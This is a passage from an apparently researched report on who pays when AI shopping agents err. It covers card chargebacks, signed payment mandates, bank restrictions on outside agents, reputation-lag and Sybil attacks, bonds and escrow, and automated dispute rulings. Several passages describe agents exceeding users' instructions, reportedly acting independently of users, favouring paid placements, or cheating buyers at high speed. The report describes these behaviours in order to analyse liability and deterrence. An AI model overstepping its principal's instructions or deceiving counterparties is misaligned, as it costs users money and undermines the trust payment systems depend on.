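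Noam Kolt reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He finds that agency law helps describe the problems, such as how much discretion an agent has and whose interests it serves. But he doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* agrees that more infrastructure is necessary, because current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper promotes its own registration system, but the gap it describes is real, since a victim can have a valid signature and still have nobody to sue.

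These positions are more compatible than they look. A judge may well be able to find a suitable rule for almost any dispute that reaches court, as the UK statement suggests, while Kolt is partly concerned with disputes that never get there. Flexible rules also weaken deterrence, because companies need to know in advance what they will have to pay for. Quoine and B2C2 waited almost three years after their trades to learn which rule applied, and even then the judges disagreed.

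The limited liability of model developers is harder to defend on grounds of deterrence. If the same fault in a model causes losses at 1,000 companies, the developer can fix it once, while the companies may be unable to inspect the model. But a developer that had to cover every bad purchase would be insuring orders whose size and number it did not control. Under a reasonable compromise, the company that deploys an agent would compensate the victim, and the developer would reimburse the company if the developer had known about the fault and neither fixed it nor warned its customers. Large customers could negotiate such a term today, but a small shop that accepts a developer's standard contract probably could not, so it would need legislation to get the same protection.

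## Payment disputes when an AI agent made the purchase

Few people would sue over a $50 order, but a cardholder can dispute one with little more than a phone call. The bank that issued the card can then recover the money from the seller through a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's dispute process. Nobody has to prove negligence, and banks already handle small claims in large numbers. But the process relies on the cardholder to spot the charge and say whether she made it, which is harder when an agent did the shopping.

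### An ordinary card dispute

Suppose a shopper finds a $120 charge from an unfamiliar shoe shop on her credit card statement. US law gives her 60 days after the bank sends the statement to complain in writing. The bank has 30 days to acknowledge the complaint and two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve it. She does not have to pay the $120 in the meantime.

With a debit card, the money has already left her account. If someone stole the card, she loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if she takes longer. Once 60 days have passed since the statement, she is not protected against further thefts that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 for most card purchases) if it provisionally returns the money.

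These rules govern the customer and her bank, while the card network's rules determine whether the bank or the shop ends up paying. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the issuing bank generally reimburses the cardholder first. It can then pass the loss to the shop's bank, and through it to the shop, unless the shop shows that the cardholder authorised the payment. Visa and Mastercard usually give the issuing bank 120 days to start a chargeback. The shop then has a few weeks to respond with evidence, such as a delivery record. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

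An agent weakens this process for both the shopper and the shop. The shopper may not recognise a shop her agent chose, so she may dispute a purchase she wanted or ignore one she should have questioned. The shop may have the correct card number and address, but these do not show whether the agent followed her instructions. The problem is worse for a company. If the buyer with 600 orders an hour pays for each one by card, it has 105,600 charges to check after 22 eight-hour days, which would take about 147 hours at five seconds per charge.

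### Four kinds of disputed purchase

Suppose the shopper had asked an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for no more than $120. Her rights depend on what went wrong and how she paid. Regulation Z applies if she paid by credit card, and Regulation E applies if she used a debit card or an electronic bank transfer.

| What happened | US credit card | US debit card or transfer | Main addition in the UK and EU |
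|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole her card details | She loses at most $50 | She usually loses at most $50 or $500, depending on when she reports it | A refund by the end of the next business day, less at most £35 or €50 |
| The agent spent $180 | Probably authorised, but she can try to reject the shoes | Authorised | 14 days to cancel most online purchases |
| She forgot to specify women's sizes, and the agent bought men's | Authorised, with a weak claim if she rejects the shoes | Authorised | 14 days to cancel |
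| The agent bought the right shoes, but she changed her mind | No valid claim | No valid claim | 14 days to cancel |

A stolen credential is the simplest case, unless the customer gave the agent her bank password. Under Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer furnished the means of access to the person who made it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the responsible US agency, has said that a customer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing a password has not furnished it, according to Prove's *CFPB Regulation E Update*. If a customer willingly gives an agent her password and a thief steals it from the agent, her case falls between these two. She has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised, because she never gave the thief access. However, *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) reports that under Citi's new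 terms, the bank may treat such transfers as authorised. The statute behind Regulation E bars customers from waiving their rights under it, so a court might not enforce that term.

Debit card users have little protection when an agent exceeds its instructions. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a transfer is presumed authorised under Regulation E once the consumer has given the agent her credentials, even if the agent does something she did not intend. Under Regulation Z, authorisation depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably produces the same result. But the regulation also lets consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The shopper could refuse the $180 shoes, although the shop would answer that it sent what her agent ordered.

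It is hard to tell whether an agent disobeyed its instructions or the instructions were badly worded. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, so the agent exceeded its authority. That argument is reasonable if the connection is impossible to make, but less clearly so if it is merely unpleasant, and somebody has to decide which conditions are implicit.

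A buyer who simply regrets a purchase has an incentive to describe it as one of the other cases. Goodwin warns merchants about this because they usually bear the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

UK and EU consumers can avoid much of this argument because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shopper can return the shoes even if neither she nor the agent made a mistake. This right does not cover flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates or custom-made goods, so it would not help with the bad flight connection. Another rule may help there, because it lets a customer ask her bank within eight weeks to refund a card payment if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. Courts would have to decide whether the authorisation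 was the customer's original instruction or the agent's acceptance of an exact price at the checkout.

European rules also make it harder for an agent to pay at all. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the rules on strong customer authentication, which require two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. The user can authenticate once and have the payment firm issue the agent a digital token that expires and works only for a narrow purpose. But the rules do not explicitly address authentication by anything other than a person, so firms may need guidance from regulators.

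A company has fewer rights than a consumer when it disputes a payment. Regulation E and most of Regulation Z's dispute rules do not apply to the buyer's orders for paper. For US wire transfers and other commercial payment orders, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised. The buyer therefore depends mainly on its contracts and, if it pays by card, on the network's rules.

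### Signed mandates

Payment companies hope to settle some of these disputes with signed mandates, which record what a principal has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two of them, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes. For the running shoes, it could work like this:

1. The shopper tells her agent what she wants. An Intent Mandate records her instructions, including the $120 limit, any preferred shops and whether the shoes must be refundable, and she signs it.
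2. The agent searches for shoes and chooses a pair.
3. A Cart Mandate records the specific purchase. The shopper either approves it herself or lets the agent complete the purchase within the limits she has already signed.
4. Software compares the two mandates. If the cart costs $180, it can refuse the payment.
5. If the payment goes through anyway, the bank can later use the mandates to see that the agent exceeded its limit.

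Card networks have added ways to identify the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives agents credentials that the banks on both sides can verify when they authorise a payment. Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and to the mandates the customer has given it. Goodwin reports that Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Compliance probably protects these companies from the network's fines, but customers can still bring claims against them.

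A mandate can prove that the shopper set a $120 limit and that the shoes in the cart cost $119, but not that they were a sensible choice when a better pair cost $90. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The agent had permission to make every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Software could catch the wrong weekend if the mandate included the dates, but it could not easily check whether the agent had understood what the family wanted or had favoured a hotel that paid for placement.

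Wagman suggests that mandates also record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask for permission, such as before it buys anything non-refundable. Software can check a condition like that, but not one like "close enough to the beach". Longer mandates take more effort to write, and more requests for permission bring back the problems of human approval. Wagman reports that OpenAI's wallet, despite its preset limits, required customers to approve each purchase at launch.

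Those approvals give a merchant good evidence, but they are weak evidence that the customer paid attention, because Anthropic's testers readily approved dangerous commands. A merchant that produces a signed cart may win a dispute it would previously have lost. Mandates should therefore make disputes quicker to decide, but may leave some customers worse off.

### Who has agreed to pay, and who should

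American Express has gone further than its competitors in offering to absorb losses. In April 2026 it announced that it would cover mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026), and Payments Dive notes that it presented itself as the first among its peers to do so. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cover applies only to US cards, the agent must have sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the company promises to cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

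This would cover the $180 shoes but not the men's shoes, which matched what the shopper asked for. Claims may also fail if the instructions include subjective words such as "best". The promise is significant, but it covers the kind of error that is easiest to prove. The company described the cover as a future service and was still developing the specifications for registering agents when it made the announcement.

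Elsewhere, companies mostly settle the question in private contracts. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026), Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya calls liability "wide open" when an agent buys something the user did not intend. Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, expects merchants to bear the risk of fraud, as they do for most online card payments. The technology researcher Matt Maher thinks merchants will also face pressure to pay for agents' mistakes, regardless of their terms, since he would probably complain to the Gap if his agent bought the wrong blazer there.

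Merchants can take back an item such as a blazer fairly cheaply, but they usually cannot see the instructions that the agent got wrong. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Freshfields considers how regulators might make banks pay, by analogy with a UK rule on scams, and warns that agents' speed and scale could make the cost significant.

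Wagman proposes asking which party could prevent the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made companies that had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. She doubts the companies now writing standards for agents will settle the question themselves, because each would prefer somebody else to pay.

By her test, AI providers should pay when an agent breaks a clear instruction, because users and merchants cannot fix the model. This may be affordable. If one order in 200 exceeded its instructions and nobody recovered any money, the losses would average about $1.09 per order, using Forter's average of $218. But OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet, so it would have to recover that cost another way. Losses from unclear instructions are harder to assign, because an agent can ask "men's or women's?" more easily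 than a user can anticipate every ambiguity, but full cover would give users little reason to be clear. The provider and the user could share those losses, while users pay for purchases they merely regret.

### Banks that block outside agents

Several large US banks are avoiding the question by keeping outside agents away from customers' money. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block these agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defended the policy on 13 October as a protection for customers and the bank. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an emerging compromise that lets agents see an account but not move money from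 it.

Banks have reason to be cautious because an agent that uses a customer's username and password looks much like the customer. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access without permission. Without that information, the bank cannot distinguish a theft from a purchase the customer's agent made against instructions, and the customer's right to a refund may depend on which it was. Fraud software does not easily solve this. Freshfields points out that many payments in quick succession normally suggest a compromised account, but an agent can make them legitimately. If the bank relaxes its alarms for agents, it may also let thieves' payments through.

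The evidence that agents have misbehaved in bank accounts is weaker. Mills relied on unnamed sources for reports of agents that seemed to act independently of their users, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had observed no rogue agents on its platforms. Banks also have a commercial interest in blocking agents, since they could otherwise lose their direct relationship with customers.

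Banks that allow some access are trying to limit what they would owe. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already placed a similar risk on customers who gave other people access. Under those terms, a customer has authorised everything a representative does, including transactions she "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. She can end the representative's authority by telling the bank and giving it a reasonable opportunity to act. A customer who withdraws an AI agent's access should likewise tell both the bank and the AI company, and keep a record.

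PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation as more people use agents. It is also unclear whether an AI company could have a bank's duties. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, Regulation E counts a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A company that offers a wallet for agents might meet that definition, and would then have to investigate errors itself.

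Agents without access to bank accounts can still shop. An agent with a card number can fill in a checkout page, and other agents can pay without a card or a bank login.

### Instant transfers and stablecoins

An instant bank transfer reaches the seller within seconds, and the payer's bank usually cannot take it back. In the United States, Regulation E still protects consumers against unauthorised instant transfers. But if the goods never arrive, the buyer has no chargeback and has to pursue the seller directly.

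The United Kingdom now requires banks, in most cases, to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The recipient's bank pays half. The rule does not cover an honest seller's late delivery or an agent's poor choice. It is unclear how it would apply if a fraudster deceived the agent and the customer knew nothing about the payment.

Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, offer even less recourse. Once a payment is final on the blockchain, normally only the recipient can return the money. Some issuers can freeze tokens, which may help after a theft, but they do not settle disputes over whether a shop sent the right item. A dispute process would make little sense for most of the agent payments made this way so far, which average about 30 cents. An investigator earning $30 an hour who spent 20 minutes on a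 claim would cost $10.

The missing chargeback matters more for a $120 purchase. Sellers may charge less when a payment is final, as in marketplaces without a clearance period, and an agent looking for the lowest price will accept those terms. If the discount is 2%, or $2.40, the shopper saves money on average only if her chance of needing a full refund through a chargeback is below 2%. The chance is probably that low for a reliable shop she has used before, but she may want the agent to pay an unknown shop by card. She could put that requirement in the mandate, or use a marketplace that holds the payment during a clearance period.

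### When one fault creates thousands of claims

Chargebacks work one transaction at a time. Suppose a fault in payment software makes sellers charge the buyer twice for one order in twenty from Friday evening to Monday morning. The buyer has 1,920 duplicate charges worth $96,000, and everyone agrees that it should get the money back. If each claim takes the buyer ten minutes, the bank 20 and the seller ten, the three sides spend 1,280 hours on them. At $30 an hour, this costs $38,400, or 40% of the money owed. If the charges are spread evenly across 300 sellers, each receives only six or seven claims and may not realise that they have a common cause.

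A fault in a popular shopping agent could leave a bank with more disputes than it can investigate on time. Suppose 5,000 of its customers report duplicate $50 debit card payments on the same day. Ten investigators who spend 20 minutes on each claim can finish 2,400 in ten business days. If the bank wanted more time for the other 2,600 claims, it would have to provisionally return $130,000 to those customers. They would have their money while they waited, but the bank would still need another 11 business days to finish their claims.

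Agents could also increase the number of claims by filing them. Under Regulation E, someone else can notify the bank on a consumer's behalf, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. An agent that checked every statement could catch charges its user would have missed. But because filing takes an agent almost no effort, it might also file a claim whenever it was unsure, and the bank has to spend 20 minutes on each one.

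Nobody has reliable figures on how many more disputes to expect. In the discussion Kahn reports, the head of the cybersecurity company Flare predicted that agents would magnify online fraud "exponentially". More fraud is plausible, but his company benefits when merchants worry about it. Forecasts from companies that sell dispute services deserve caution for the same reason, especially if they count every new agent purchase as a likely source of claims.

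For duplicate charges, a bank could accept one claim covering all the charges caused by the same fault. The buyer would submit a list of reference numbers and an explanation, software would find the matching pairs, and an investigator would check a sample by hand. Card networks would have to let the bank recover money from hundreds of sellers using that shared evidence, while allowing a seller to object if it had shipped two orders. Combining claims works much less well when 5,000 shoppers say that an agent chose the wrong shoes. They may all have used the same faulty model, but each gave it different instructions, so a person or program still has to compare those instructions with each purchase.

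## Reputation, and deposits in its place

A refund compensates one customer but does not protect the next one from a dishonest seller. In most markets, later customers protect themselves by reading bad reviews and buying elsewhere. Suppose a shop gains $5 by sending cheap paper in place of good paper, then loses ten later sales, each worth $2 in profit, because of the resulting review. The shop ends up $15 worse off without a bank or judge being involved.

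Bad reviews deter a shop from cheating only if the shop keeps the same identity, since it could otherwise escape them by changing its name. Customers also have to report honestly, and the news has to reach other customers before the shop can cheat many of them. An agent's speed matters most for this last condition.

### When news travels too slowly

A seller with no scruples compares what it can gain before the news gets out with what its good name is worth. Cheating pays if

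gain per transaction × transactions per hour × hours of reputation lag > value of keeping the identity

The table assumes a gain of $5 per sale.

| Seller | Sales before the news arrives | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| A person making 20 sales a day, seven-day lag | 140 | $700 |
| An agent making 10 sales a second, one-hour lag | 36,000 | $180,000 |
| The same agent, 14-second lag | 140 | $700 |
| The same agent, two-day lag | 1,728,000 | $8.64 million |

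If the person earns $2 per sale honestly, the business makes $14,600 a year, and few people would give that up for $700. The agent's choice is less obvious than the table suggests, because an agent that always makes ten sales a second earns $72,000 an hour honestly and would be giving up a very valuable reputation for two and a half hours' income. The greater danger is an agent that trades at a small shop's pace for months and then cheats at full speed. Its reputation is worth perhaps $14,600 a year, and an hour of cheating brings in twelve times that. An agent that sells data could send out 36,000 worthless answers in that hour, far more than the number of parcels a person could pack.

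A good reputation can make cheating more attractive, because customers hand more money to a seller they trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee of 6 cents on each dollar it handles but could steal 70 cents of it. If the agent values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's, an endless stream of 6-cent fees is worth 60 cents today. This is less than it could steal, so a better reputation increases its temptation. If it discounts the future by only 5%, the fees are worth $1.20 and a better reputation makes it more careful. The amounts are illustrative, and this simple comparison holds when reputations change slowly.

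Faster reporting shortens only part of the delay. In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, a 2022 summary of a doctoral thesis, Sirur separates the time customers take to judge a deal from the time their judgement takes to spread. Software can spread a complaint in seconds, but a buyer can't complain about the wrong grade of paper until it arrives.

### A model of the attack

An earlier paper with the same title, by Sirur and Muller (2019), formally models an attacker that exploits these delays to cheat users. Several users can deal with the one attacker. Each pair of users shares everything they know about the attacker at random moments, some pairs more often than others. The attacker also gets chances to act at random moments, and each time it can deal honestly with a user, cheat a user or wait.

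A user counts the good and bad deals it has heard about an attacker and refuses to deal with it if the bad ones weigh too heavily. Users accept an attacker they know nothing about, since otherwise no newcomer could enter the market. Sirur and Muller call it a reputation lag attack when the attacker profits more than it would if everyone learned of every deal at once.

They prove that if users give old and new deals equal weight, the attacker does best to deal honestly first, wait for word of this to spread, and then cheat until users refuse to deal with it. They also prove that once the cheating begins, more frequent communication between users cannot improve the attacker's chances. Even if the attacker knows in advance when users will talk, they show that working out whether a given number of cheats is possible is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

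The last result offers little protection, because a cheat can succeed with an imperfect plan. In Sirur's later simulations, a sufficiently fast attacker had to wait only about as long as news of one good deal took to spread, and could then cheat as often as possible. Speed affected the attacker's success more than anything else Sirur tested. Choosing victims poorly connected to other users helped only a little.

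The model has no prices, so it cannot show when cheating would be profitable. It also assumes that users recognise a bad deal immediately and never lie about it, and that the attacker keeps one identity. Sirur and Muller knew of no well-documented real attack, though they suspected that people had classified some attacks under other names.

Sirur suggests giving recent deals more weight, so that months of good behaviour can't offset a sudden burst of cheating. A marketplace could also limit how fast a seller trades. With a one-hour lag, a cap of 140 sales an hour would reduce the agent's gain from $180,000 to $700. Honest sellers sometimes get a rush of orders, so a weekly limit might be more practical than an hourly one. But an attacker that waited for the right moment could still use the whole week's allowance at once.

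### New names and false crowds

A cheat that can open a new account loses only the time and money it takes to build up the new one. Friedman and Resnick stressed in their 2001 work on cheap pseudonyms, which Gatta and colleagues build on, that this weakens reputation. Agents can make rebuilding faster as well as cheaper. A shop with 20 sales a day needs 50 days to complete 1,000 good sales, while an agent with ten sales a second needs 100 seconds, provided it can find the customers. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer, but this penalises honest newcomers for the behaviour of dishonest ones.

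Having to restart under a new name is still a punishment. In most of the simulations by Gatta and colleagues, cheating was the best choice in fewer situations if the cheat had to restart than if it could keep its old name with a lower score. A cheat that kept its name still attracted business because of its long history. A marketplace may therefore deter more cheating by closing a proven cheat's account than by letting it keep its history, even if the cheat can return.

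One party can also pose as many independent identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. A dishonest seller might create 100 false customers to praise it, or spread its cheating over 100 accounts so that none collects many complaints. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, shows how easily such numbers can arise. In early 2026, Wiz gained access to the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so a short program could have added millions more. Running 88 agents is not necessarily dishonest, but agents on Moltbook earned reputation through votes, and 88 votes from one owner would look like votes from 88 independent users.

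### What happened with ERC-8004

The best-studied reputation system for agents is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for three public registries on a blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores customers' ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. *ERC-8004* mostly leaves other services to turn ratings into reliable scores, and it warns that false identities could inflate an agent's reputation.

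Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026. By then, people had registered more than 173,000 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The validation registry was not yet in use on any of the three.

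The early registrations were also concentrated among a few owners. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents there appeared within eight hours and that ten wallets held just over half of them. One address later wrote 645 of the 980 ratings that those 10,000 agents received.

An agent's owner is not allowed to rate it, but can easily do so from a new wallet. Other reviewers do not have to show that they bought anything. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without a payment record or a link to a completed task. Xiong and colleagues looked for single users posing as many reviewers by tracing which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers with a common source.

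| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing them | Median cost of submitting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

Wallets funded from the same source don't necessarily have the same owner, since a company might fund wallets for unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had other reviewers, the flagged ratings typically lowered the score by about nine points.

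The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this but would not stop a patient attacker. To raise an agent with *n* ratings to a target average, an attacker needs

*n* × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

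ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. The typical agent needed only one. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

These figures show that the scores are easy to fake, but Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on them. The figures also don't show how much business agents do, because most of it happens outside the registry. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no reviewers by 9 June 2026 and classed them as inactive, but some may have had customers who left no rating.

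Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, requiring proof of payment, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. A median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score. Proof of payment would exclude people who bought nothing, but a seller could still buy from itself through a second wallet and get its money back, minus the fees. A limit for each principal would be much stronger, but the registry doesn't identify the principals, whereas a marketplace that verifies its members' businesses does.

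As another safeguard, the standard's published text requires an agent to authorise a customer before the customer can rate it, but the contracts in use do not enforce this. The rule would stop strangers from rating the agent, though a dishonest agent could withhold permission from the customers it planned to cheat.

### Bonds, escrow and exposure caps

A bond is money that a seller deposits in advance and forfeits if someone proves it broke the rules. It can deter cheating even if other customers never hear about it. The bond has to be larger than what the seller could gain by cheating before someone stops it, so the agent with a one-hour lag would need to deposit more than $180,000. If only half of all cheating led to forfeiture, the bond would have to be twice as large. It also has to stay locked until customers have time to check their last orders, or the seller could withdraw it while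 the bad paper was still in the post.

Gatta and colleagues illustrate how large a bond must be to work without help from reputation. Suppose an agent handles $10,000, from which it could steal $7,000 or earn an honest fee of $600. If locking up money costs nothing, the bond has to exceed $6,400. If the agent loses 5% of the bond's value in other income each period, the minimum rises to about $6,740, because the bond makes honest work less profitable. Within the model's assumptions, raising the bond never increases the number of situations in which cheating is the best choice. Gatta and colleagues warn that this could change if the bond cost the agent more than it earned in fees from honest work.

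A bond protects people less if its owner pledges it several times. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) finds that when the same deposit backs several obligations, total exposure grows much as it does with borrowed money. If the agent used one $180,000 bond in five marketplaces and cheated in all of them for an hour, it would gain $900,000 and leave all five with claims to the same $180,000. Each marketplace therefore has to hold its own bond or know about the other claims.

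Escrow prevents the seller from gaining by cheating, instead of punishing the cheating afterwards. A third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it when the goods arrive as agreed. A related Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, does this for agents' work: the customer pays in advance, the agent submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer. Escrow works even if the seller has no history and will never trade again. However, it tempts the buyer to reject good work, and it ties up money. If the buyer with 600 orders an hour waits two eight-hour working days for each delivery, about $480,000 will be in escrow at any time.

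Buyers can also limit how much they entrust to new sellers. A buyer might allow each newcomer $200 of unfinished orders and raise the limit as deliveries arrive, but a cheat with 1,000 identities could then take $200,000. A single limit for all newcomers together is safer. If that limit is $5,000, the buyer can lose at most that much to new sellers before it notices, however many there are. But honest newcomers then compete for the same $5,000, and a dishonest one can use it all up just to keep the others out.

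### Lightning's price for a good name

Lightning is a network for fast bitcoin payments. Each payment passes through a chain of computers, called nodes, which earn a small fee if it succeeds. The link between two nodes can carry only a limited number of unfinished payments, so an attacker can block it at almost no cost by sending payments and leaving them unfinished.

*Hybrid Jamming Mitigation* describes tests of a defence that combines an exposure cap with a reputation that is expensive to abuse. Each node opens part of a link's capacity to anyone and reserves the rest for neighbours with a good reputation. A neighbour's reputation is the total fees its payments have earned the node over about six months, minus an allowance for unfinished payments. A neighbour can use the reserved part of a link only if its reputation is at least what that link earns in two weeks, roughly the longest that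 an attacker can hold a payment. An attacker therefore has to pay the node about as much as the node could lose in the attack. A small additional fee on every payment attempt, successful or not, covers attacks that use many payments designed to fail quickly.

In a test network of 50 nodes with simulated traffic, attackers built up a reputation and then blocked one link for ten minutes. They had paid the target about 20% more than it would normally have earned in two weeks. Using many fake identities doesn't make the attack cheaper, because each identity has to earn its own reputation by paying real fees.

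Other attacks used the system to harm honest nodes. In one, the attacker offered free routes to attract other people's payments and then held those payments for five hours. The target attributed the delays to the neighbours that had passed the payments on, and they lost their reputations. The target's income fell to 15% of normal, while the attacker paid little more than the cost of opening 11 links. The developers responded by also checking the reputation of the node that would receive the payment next. This stopped the attack in their test, which they ran only twice.

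A reader of the results pointed out a more basic problem. Suppose a link earns *R* every two weeks, in equal shares from *n* neighbours. Over 24 weeks each neighbour builds up a reputation of 12*R*/*n*, which reaches the required *R* only if *n* is 12 or less. With 13 neighbours, nobody qualifies, even if they all behave honestly. The same reader found cases in which an attacker could raise the threshold by sending extra traffic, and in one of them the target lost half its income.

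A marketplace for agents could adapt the idea by basing a seller's limit on the commission it has paid. With a 1% commission, a seller that had completed 1,000 orders of $50 would have paid $500, and could have up to $500 of unfinished orders without a bond or escrow. Buying from itself to raise the limit would cost the seller money, unlike praising itself on ERC-8004. On Lightning, the node that suffers the attack also receives the fees, but in a marketplace the operator would receive the commission while buyers bore the losses, so the operator would have to set the commission aside to compensate them. The operator would also have to estimate the possible harm, which is much harder for a faulty server than for a blocked link.

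### Who can afford a bond and who decides its fate

Deposits favour sellers that already have money. An honest start-up with $2,000 cannot deposit $180,000, while a well-financed cheat can. Some models leave this problem out. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), for instance, assumes that providers can replace a forfeited deposit immediately and never run out of money. Reputation also excludes newcomers, as the Lightning example shows, but they can earn a reputation by working and may have no comparable way to raise a deposit.

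The obstacle is much smaller if the bond depends on how fast the seller trades. A bond slightly above $100 is enough for 20 sales an hour, a gain of $5 per sale and a one-hour lag. The start-up could leave part of its earnings on deposit and speed up as the bond grew. An insurer could also guarantee the bond for a fee. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of cash, but leaves the details to later work.

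Somebody also has to decide when a seller forfeits its bond. Software can do this immediately if the offence is publicly recorded, such as a missed deadline on a blockchain. *A Repeated-Game Framework* points out that this removes doubt about whether punishment will follow. Other offences need a judgement, and ERC-8004 leaves the rules on forfeiture to whoever runs each validation service.

While a decision is pending, the marketplace can freeze the bond and suspend the seller. But that also lets a competitor shut down an honest seller with a false complaint. The marketplace could require a small deposit with each complaint, which would discourage false ones but also some genuine complaints about $50 orders.

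## Automatic rulings and human appeal

A marketplace that freezes a seller's bond has to rule on the complaint before the freeze ruins an honest business. A program can rule quickly, but the loser will accept the ruling only if both sides agreed on the rules beforehand, both can check the evidence, and neither controls whoever decides. Somebody must also be able to enforce the remedy, and the loser needs a way to appeal.

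The marketplace can write the rules, set up signed logs and hold deposits before anything goes wrong. When something does go wrong, only the decision and the appeal take time, and the decision can take effect provisionally during the appeal. The Korea Exchange had a day before settling HanMag's trades but could not use it because there was no agreed rule.

| Design | Working example | Usual time to a ruling | Suitable disputes |
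|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | eBay's automated dispute handling | Seconds, once the data are in | Facts that a database records |
| Periodic settlement | Online advertising | Once a month | Many small differences between two counts |
| Jurors with money at stake | The blockchain systems Kleros and UMA | Days to weeks | Questions that strangers can answer from public evidence |
| AI draft, human decision | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | Weeks | Contract disputes that documents can settle |

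### Rules that need only data

Colin Rule directed eBay's online dispute resolution from 2003 to 2011. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, he reports that the company had more than $80 billion in annual sales and 800 million items for sale at any moment. The system he built came to handle more than 60 million disputes a year, typically over purchases of $70 to $100, and software resolved about 90% of them. If a person had spent 20 minutes on every dispute, eBay would have needed about 10,000 full-time staff, compared with about 1,000 to handle only the 10% that software didn't resolve.

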